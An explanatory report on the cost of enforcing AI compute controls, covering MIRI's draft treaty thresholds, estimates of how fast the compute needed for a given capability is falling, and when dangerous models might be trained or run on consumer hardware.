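# The cost of enforcing AI compute controls as capable models come within reach of consumer hardware

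## What are compute controls, and why does their cost depend on the computing a capable model needs?

Compute controls are rules that restrict or monitor the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means processing power. The mildest controls require a company to tell its government about a very large AI project. The strictest proposals would ban projects above a certain size anywhere in the world and send inspectors to check. Some controls already exist. In October 2022, for example, the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI.

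Developers of AI systems need chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating the chips. A chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time, whereas anyone who has a copy of data, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it again at almost no cost. The most capable models also need thousands of specialised chips, which sit in a fairly small number of very large buildings.

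Enforcement is cheap while capable models need large machines, because there are far fewer large machines than small ones. That may change, because better methods reduce the computing that a given ability requires. A rule against the same ability must then cover smaller machines, and therefore many more of them.

### Units and stages

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a computing job is the number of FLOP it takes. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about four million years to finish 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the law blog Inside Privacy's digest of that scientific report.

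FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures a machine's speed, while FLOP counts the operations a job takes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the two as "hardware capacity" and "total operations". Regulators have to watch both, because a slow machine can finish a large job if it runs for long enough.

The usual yardstick for speed is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. One H100-equivalent (H100e) means 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, in the definition of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The eight billion people would need about 34 hours to match one second of that. The gap to household equipment is much smaller than the price suggests: an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of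 most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, where Scher and his co-authors work.)

The stages of a model's life need very different amounts of compute. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, a model learns from an enormous body of data, which produces a long list of numbers called its "weights". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that this may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, for a leading model. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that it typically uses less than 1% of the pre-training compute. Inference is the use of the trained model, such as to answer a question. It takes up most of the world's AI compute because so many people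 use these systems at once, but one copy of a leading model runs on a few GPUs.

Memory, as well as speed, limits what a small machine can run. While a model runs, its weights normally have to sit in accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the AI chips. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. That would fill the drive of an ordinary laptop, and accelerator memory is far scarcer than drive space.

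The difference between training and inference explains why most proposals concentrate on training. If nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, the authorities need to watch only hardware that could train one. Once such a model exists, they also need to watch hardware that could run it.

### Why large-scale computing is governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers make it. All four properties are strongest at industrial scale.

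How easily a computing facility can be detected depends on its size and electricity use. The paper describes an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Such facilities can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their owners need permits and a grid connection. Sixteen H100s would fit in a back room and, at the paper's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly what twenty homes use. A single H100 draws about as much as an electric heater. Even large facilities can be hard to detect, because an owner can build underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres do ordinary computing, so an inspector who has found one still does not know what runs in it.

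Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. This currently helps regulators, because most AI developers rent their computing, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. A government can cut off a customer by ordering the provider to refuse service. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. People who own a gaming PC don't need a provider, so to exclude them the state has to stop the sale or take the machine.

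Officials can easily measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, but these figures don't always show what the chips are used for. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they base their rules on raw speed. Raw speed is good evidence that a hall of 10,000 H100s is used for AI, but a fast chip in someone's bedroom may only be there to run demanding video games.

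The concentrated supply chain is the most durable of the four properties. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Small chips also come from few factories, so this property would remain even if capable models needed only small chips. However, it helps only with new chips, and Barnett judges it considerably easier to track production than to track chips already sold. Inspectors can also now tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large high-speed memory and specialised circuits. If ordinary chips were enough for dangerous work, that distinction would be useless, and inspectors would have to track a factory's whole output.

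Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, who advocate compute governance, accept in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that falling compute requirements make AI development harder to detect and harder to keep others out of. They argue that how much this weakens compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. As long as more compute still produces a better model, they expect the best models to come from a few rich developers, whom governments can continue to supervise. This is persuasive if the aim is to supervise the leading developers. It is little help to anyone who wants to ban models above a fixed level of danger, because a model that is dangerous today will be just as dangerous when it is ten times cheaper to make and no longer the best.

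The same paper recommends leaving small-scale computing out of regulation, mainly to protect privacy and civil liberties. A ban that is extended to smaller machines as they gain a capability will eventually conflict with that recommendation. Some specialised systems already raise this conflict. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4.

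### A worked example of a ban

The rest of this report uses as its example a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Unlike most discussion of compute limits, it contains enough numbers to calculate with. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Governments have not adopted it, and Scher and colleagues call their thresholds best guesses.

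The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of a finished model, including fine-tuning) above 10^23 FLOP. It limits post-training separately because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them are open for download. The drafters do not think anyone can stop people from using those models, but they think preventing large modifications is feasible. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report a training run beforehand, open the code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The drafters' commentary instead describes reporting without approval in this range, so the draft is not yet consistent. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely, and existing models would stay in use.

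Owners would also have to place any cluster above 16 H100e in a declared facility, and governments would register it and admit inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. As MIRI admits, it is doubtful that inspectors could reliably find clusters of this size.

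These limits are low by current standards. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, and that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025 that were slightly behind the frontier, took four to five times that much compute. MIRI chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and because it expected algorithms to improve for one or two years before any treaty took effect.

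The hardware rule is there to make the training rule hold. A cap on the speed of unmonitored clusters does not make a forbidden run impossible, only very slow. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the figure is easy to check:

- 730 days is about 63 million seconds, and 16 chips running for that long supply about 1.01 billion chip-seconds.
- 10^24 FLOP divided by 1.01 billion chip-seconds is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or close to 10^15 useful operations per second from each chip.

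Scher and colleagues get 9.9 × 10^14 by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 works about twice as fast as in 16-bit, and a utilisation of 50%, meaning that half of the theoretical speed goes into useful work. They call these parameters "realistic but optimistic". The result equals the chip's full 16-bit speed, which no real training run sustains in 16-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the run would last four years, and with 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, more than three. Two years is therefore near the short end for someone who evades the rule with permitted hardware. MIRI adds that a run of that length would be unprecedented and might be noticed.

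The draft's safety margin is therefore the time training takes, and better algorithms shorten it. If a new method matched the abilities of a 10^24 FLOP model with a tenth of the compute, the same sixteen unregistered chips would train such a model in 73 days. This is why the draft also restricts AI research.

### The question in numbers

Suppose that a dangerous model needed 10^26 FLOP, about the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. This figure is only for illustration and is not an estimate of where danger begins. The table applies the rate from MIRI's calculation as the requirement falls.

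| Fall in the compute needed | Compute needed | H100s to finish in 100 days | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | about 11,700 | 200 years |
| Tenfold | 10^25 FLOP | about 1,170 | 20 years |
| Thousandfold | 10^23 FLOP | about 12 | 73 days |
| Millionfold | 10^20 FLOP | a hundredth of one | under 2 hours |

After a thousandfold fall in the computing needed, the job fits on hardware that the draft leaves unregistered. After a millionfold fall, a consumer PC with a tenth to a third of an H100's speed could do it in roughly four to twelve days, if its memory were large enough. Barnett reports that published estimates of the pace of this fall range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring therefore has to expand over time or be large from the start.

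The cost of that expansion depends on how many owners and sites hold the chips, as well as on the number of chips. The 11,700 H100s in the first row may belong to one company and stand in one building, where a single team of inspectors could watch them all. Matching their combined speed would take between 35,000 and 117,000 gaming PCs, nearly all with different owners and addresses, and inspectors would find nothing forbidden at most of those addresses. Barnett thinks that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A government would have to budget for the cases between today's data centres and that end point, which means estimating how many devices, owners and sites it must watch when the dangerous amount of compute has fallen tenfold, a thousandfold or a millionfold.

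## How fast is the computing needed for a given capability falling?

A government would have much less time at the top of Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold a year than at the bottom. After one year, the two-year training run on sixteen unregistered H100s would take eight months at the lower rate and twelve days at the higher rate.

The usual formula for this fall assumes a steady rate:

C(t) = C0 / a^t

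If a capability needs compute C0 today and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the capability will need C0/a^t after t years. If a is 3, the requirement drops to a third after one year and a ninth after two. It takes ln F / ln a years to fall by a factor of F.

Researchers cannot directly observe how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. To estimate it, they need to know how much compute went into each of many models, how well each performs, and when each came out. Developers often keep the compute figures secret. Performance is hard to compare over long periods because models soon reach top marks on any one benchmark (a standard test), which then no longer separates good models from better ones.

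Researchers can pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the compute fell. Alternatively, they can fit a statistical model that links compute, performance and time. Anson Ho, who led two of the main studies, reviews both methods in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. He thinks the first method suffers from having only a handful of models at each level of performance, and the second from assumptions that may be wrong.

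### The main estimates

The figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023. The paper estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two to six, also from a 2024 study.

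This estimate covers only pre-training and is now mainly of historical interest. It also falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Ho accepts in his review that correcting this could make the rate up to nine times slower. He also reports a much wider interval for the same study, 1.5 to 64, calculated with updated data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with short-lived benchmarks by joining 38 of them together. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models to place every model and every benchmark on one scale, so that they could compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard ones. They then assumed that

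capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit a model gets from extra compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they needed families of models that share a training recipe and differ in compute. Only three had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

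Because k is in an exponent, small differences in it greatly change the estimated fall in computing needed. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives a fourfold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a twentyfold one. Estimates of the yearly factor range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it.

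MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates, using models from 2023 to 2025. It measures capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any model before them. The median slope is a sixteenfold fall in compute per year, and an average using weights that the author chose by judgement is about sixtyfold.

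The individual slopes run from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One compute-heavy model, xAI's Grok 3, exaggerates the steepest slope. It was the first to reach that capability level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, though no algorithm improved that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the slope at that level is still about 3,000-fold a year. After a critic objected in the comments to *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the full version of the post, the author removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1-405B. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the median is the more robust figure. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

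A comparison of two Alibaba models makes a figure in this range more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and outscored it. The author and the critic also made similar forecasts. As of September 2025, the least training compute used to reach one level of the index was an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The author expected that requirement to fall twentyfold within a year, and the critic expected it to fall about thirteenfold. Either fall would take the compute needed for that level of ability from well above the draft treaty's cap on training to well below it.

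The table shows what each rate would mean if it held steady.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Halving time | Tenfold fall | Thousandfold fall | Millionfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7.6 months | 25 months | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 months | 15 months | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 3 months | 10 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
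| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 2 months | 7 months | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is that the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He adds that this guess might change from one day to the next.

### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Estimates of frontier progress measure how far better methods alone would improve the most capable models. Catch-up may well be faster, because followers know that the goal is possible, may learn how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's model to train their own.

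Training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. The Epoch AI review cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left the distilled models they could identify out of their 2025 study. MIRI includes distilled models in its analysis, reasoning that developers will use whatever models exist.

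The better rate to use for a ban depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If nobody has trained one, a small developer has nothing to distil and must reach the capability through better methods and data, so the lower rates are more relevant. Once such a model exists and outsiders can obtain its weights or outputs, the catch-up rate applies. A ban that starts before the first dangerous model is trained therefore has more time than the sixteenfold or sixtyfold figure implies.

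Part of the recent fall also reflects a shift of compute from training to inference. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they reach a given score with less training but more inference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A single gain of that size raises a trend measured over two years, and it may not happen again. The MIRI post counts the full gain from reasoning models because running costs are usually small. One study it cites produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That reasoning is fair for someone who wants to do one harmful thing, but less so for tasks that need a great deal of inference.

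Better data accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes alone by a factor of 3.7. Most of the datasets are selections from the same scrape of the web, so gains from better selection will eventually run out. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection helps large models less, because they have the capacity to absorb poor text along with the good.

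Benchmarks can exaggerate all of these rates. Developers tune newer models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a small new model may match an old large one on these tests but do worse in practice. Ho's review treats this as a reason for only slightly more scepticism, since some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. A government that used benchmark scores to decide when a capability needs little computing would probably act somewhat too early.

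Some of the agreement between studies is also weaker than it looks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score falls five to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to algorithms after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two measurements as agreeing because such figures are close to the pre-training rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the two measurements describe different things, and that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. This more cautious reading seems right here, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

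### Do small training runs benefit as much as large ones?

The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If some improvements work only in very large runs, the compute requirement may fall quickly for large companies but slowly for someone with a few chips. This is the main objection to using the high rates for a ban.

Gundlach and colleagues removed recent innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The modern version was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the type of network that researchers used for text before they adopted the transformer design of today's language models. Including published estimates for innovations they did not test, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

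They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, roughly the scale they assign to 2023, gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against data, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and all other improvements multiply it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only twentyfold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for chips.

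Other small-scale evidence supports this. Patel and Han find that data and recipes together cut the computing needed by only 1.57-fold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examines a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The contest results, combined with earlier records, imply a fall of about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026 with the data held constant, and about 2.2-fold with better data. At 1.6-fold a year, a tenfold fall takes nearly five years.

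Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate compute-dependent advances, which help mainly at large scale, from compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They put the transformer in the first group, along with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The second group includes layer normalisation, which steadies training, and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. They credit the second group with a large portion of the gains, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that all the scale-independent changes they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that the division isn't clean, because some compute-dependent advances gain far more from scale than others.

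These results are less reassuring than they first appear, because "small" means something different in the experiments than in a ban. At the rate in MIRI's calculation, one H100 performs 10^19 FLOP in under three hours. Sixteen of them reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, a scale at which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain in the thousands. The unregistered clusters in the draft treaty are thus large enough to benefit from most of the known scale-dependent advances. However, the extrapolation is weak. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), and Ho's review calls it heroic to stretch the results over five orders of magnitude.

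Scale-dependence matters more for the long falls in the table. A requirement of 10^26 FLOP could drop quickly at first, then more slowly as it reached sizes where fewer advances help. Suppose it fell sixfold a year down to 10^22 FLOP and 1.6-fold a year after that. The first stage would take about five years, and the next hundredfold another ten. The steady formula gives less than eight years for the same millionfold fall. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured where such a slowdown would begin, but the possibility is a good reason to trust the tenfold column of the table more than the millionfold one.

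A ban could also change the trend. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially, because researchers could neither use nor discover the advances that need scale. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a long-term compute limit might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs. These algorithms would undermine a ban the most. The past rate of progress is a poor guide to how quickly they would appear, because most leading researchers have not had to look for them.

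### Cheaper chips

Better hardware lowers the price of each operation, so more people can afford the same run, but it does not change C(t), which counts operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites a finding that the GPUs used for machine learning double in performance per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Gundlach compares the rental price of a leading chip in 2019 with that of an H100 in 2024 and gets an elevenfold improvement in five years, or 1.6-fold a year.

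If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed capability by a factor of a each year, and hardware performance per dollar rises by a factor of h, the price of training to that capability falls by a factor of a × h each year. With h at 1.4, a tenfold fall in price takes about 19 months if a is 3 and about 9 months if a is 16. Hardware gains therefore shorten that time noticeably if algorithms improve slowly, but hardly at all if they improve fast.

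Hardware progress affects the draft treaty's two limits differently. The training cap counts FLOP, so cheaper chips don't change it. The limit of 16 H100e restricts computing speed, which will get cheaper. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $250,000 in 2027, and more people could own one without breaking any rule.

### Who gains from the fall

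Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends in one formula, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware (f_h) determines how much compute an investment of i dollars buys, and algorithms (f_a) determine the performance p that this compute yields. As both improve, a given performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys a better model (the performance effect), which helps the large developers too.

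The two effects imply that the biggest spenders reach a new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets, then individuals and small groups. By the time the last group reaches it, the leaders usually have more capable models. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments and leading developers can use this delay to learn what a dangerous capability does and prepare for it, for example by using the stronger models to find security flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

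The leaders' advantage can shrink when performance reaches a ceiling, beyond which extra compute brings little benefit. Pilz and colleagues discuss technical and practical ceilings, but a cap on training compute would have a similar effect. A company that obeyed a limit of 10^24 FLOP could still improve its models through better methods, but it could no longer use more compute than a smaller developer at the limit, or than someone training in secret on sixteen H100s for two years. The access effect would continue for all of them, while defenders would lose the lead in model quality that Pilz and colleagues' argument relies on.

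## When could a dangerous model be trained, adapted or run on consumer hardware?

The owner of a good gaming PC can already run a capable AI model on it and, with some skill, adapt one. Training a model like GPT-4 from scratch on the same PC would take thousands of years. Running, adapting and training a dangerous model therefore become possible on consumer hardware at different times, depending on how much compute the model needs.

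### What "dangerous" could mean

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm itself or substantially help people develop a model that can. He also includes any model that someone could modify to do either. By this definition, a system that automated AI research would be dangerous even if it never harmed anyone directly. An apparently harmless open model would also be dangerous if a little further training could make it harmful.

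Some open models can already do lesser kinds of harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A ban on that capability would come too late, because the weights are already public. The draft treaty aims to prevent much worse harm, and the compute required for that is unknown.

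MIRI explains why forecasts can't establish how much compute a dangerous model would need. The best-known method uses scaling laws, which predict how a model's errors in guessing text shrink as training compute grows. These laws don't directly predict what the model will be able to do, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore describes its compute limits as a gamble. It is betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods that exist when the treaty starts, and that 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody would monitor training, won't be enough even with methods that researchers develop illegally afterwards.

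*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* points out that there is no way to calculate a safe amount of computing power, as nuclear engineers can for the amount of uranium in one place. The essay treats a single Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, as almost certainly safe and the ten largest supercomputers as almost certainly able to run a superpowerful AI. Consumer hardware falls between these two extremes, and the essay leaves open where in that range the danger begins.

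### Training

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, about half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. A gaming GPU might sustain 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of the rate that MIRI assumes for an H100. At that rate, training would take about 3,200 years. The GPU would perform about 8 × 10^20 FLOP in 90 days, so the compute requirement would have to fall by a factor of about 13,000 for it to finish training in that time.

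The table gives the wait for this GPU and for other hardware at the four rates from the previous section. The cluster runs at MIRI's optimistic rate. The laptop and phone speeds are assumed round numbers, not measurements.

| Hardware | Assumed speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 90 days | Wait at 3x a year | At 6x | At 16x | At 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
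| Gaming GPU | 10^14 | 8 × 10^20 | 8.6 years | 5.3 years | 3.4 years | 2.3 years |
| Laptop | 10^13 | 8 × 10^19 | 10.7 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Phone | 10^12 | 8 × 10^18 | 12.8 years | 7.9 years | 5.1 years | 3.4 years |

Counting from late 2026, the date for the gaming GPU is 2035 at the lowest rate and early 2029 at the highest. The cluster is almost 16,000 times faster than the phone, but at sixtyfold a year the phone would reach the same point little more than two years after the cluster. At that rate, a government would have almost no time to adjust between one class of device and the next.

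If a device is ten times slower than the table assumes, its date is only 2.1 years later at the lowest rate (threefold a year) and seven months later at the highest (sixtyfold). The assumed compute requirement is much more uncertain than the speeds. If the capability needs 10^27 FLOP today, every date is 4.2 years later at the lowest rate and 1.1 years later at the highest.

The calculation also assumes that better methods help small runs as much as large ones, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. If efficiency gains slow from sixfold a year to 1.6-fold below 10^22 FLOP, as in that section's illustration, the gaming GPU's wait rises from about five years to nine, and the phone's from eight to nineteen. The sixteen H100s still need two and a half years, because they can perform more than 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. The dates for small clusters are therefore more reliable than those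 for household devices.

Memory is a further obstacle at home. During training, a machine has to store each parameter, the correction it is about to apply and running averages of earlier corrections. Standard methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, so a gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory can train a model with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest model in Epoch AI's August 2025 comparison of models for gaming GPUs has 4.2 billion. Someone training a dangerous model at home would have to keep it unusually small or use slower methods that save memory.

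The amount of data is less of a problem. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so 8 × 10^20 FLOP would train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 90 billion tokens. Public datasets contain far more than that. High-quality data is harder to get, particularly if the best data consists of outputs from a stronger model that its owner keeps private.

Developers also use compute on experiments and failed runs, which the table leaves out. If the successful run accounts for a tenth of the total, the date again comes later, by 2.1 years at the lowest rate (threefold a year) and seven months at the highest (sixtyfold). Better hardware brings the date forward. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, the gaming GPU's wait falls from 8.6 years to 6.6 at the lowest rate, but only from 2.3 to 2.1 at the highest.

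Individuals could afford to train a capable model well before they could train one at home. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a projection that the cost of training to a given capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. That is about fourfold a year, close to the combined effect of threefold algorithmic progress and 1.4-fold hardware progress each year. Kembery calculates that training a model in 2029 to match the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. But someone with that budget would probably rent data-centre chips, which a government can control through the provider.

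Training a current model still takes far more compute than the gaming GPU can supply. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 5,400 times what the gaming GPU can do in 90 days.

### Running

A model can require a data centre to train but only a single GPU to run, because training takes far more compute than generating text at a useful speed. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data. Training on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion. At 100 tokens a second, one copy of the model would need more than 9,000 years to generate that many.

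Memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, usually limits how fast a model runs for one person at home. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 billion FLOP per token, so a gaming GPU at 10^14 FLOP/s could in principle generate about 1,500 tokens a second. But the GPU also has to read the weights from memory for every token. If the weights take up 16 gigabytes and the GPU reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, it can generate only about 60 tokens a second. If the weights don't all fit on the card, some have to be fetched from the PC's ordinary memory, which is much slower.

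Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight less precisely. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Storing them at 4 bits takes a quarter of the space, usually with some loss of quality. The table counts only the weights, but a running model also needs some memory for the text it is processing.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
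|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | a recent phone |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | one 24 GB gaming GPU |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | two 24 GB gaming GPUs |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | about twenty 24 GB gaming GPUs, or a server |

Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models save time more than memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it reads about a tenth as much from memory as an ordinary model of its size. The machine still has to keep all 30 billion available, because the next token may need different ones. But the reduced reading makes slower memory more usable, so an owner who accepts slower output can run a model that is too big for the graphics card's memory.

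In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one RTX 5090, a gaming GPU that cost under $2,500, with the best models of any size. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December.

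Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer because of benchmark tuning, which is more likely with small open models. In its data, Microsoft's Phi 4, released in December 2024 with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on the science questions. Anthropic's best model from six months earlier scored 54%, so Phi 4 was about six months behind on this measure. It was more than eighteen months behind on LMArena, where people choose between the answers of two models, because it rated below the GPT-4 of June 2023.

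Epoch AI's list of its work on open models included no newer study of consumer GPUs as of late October 2026, but its May 2026 data allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, few enough to run on one gaming GPU at 4 bits per parameter. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. That is between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025), so the Alibaba model was about 10 to 12 months behind the frontier. This is only one model, and the uncertainty range for its score is 141 to 151, but it gives no sign that the lag for consumer hardware has grown much.

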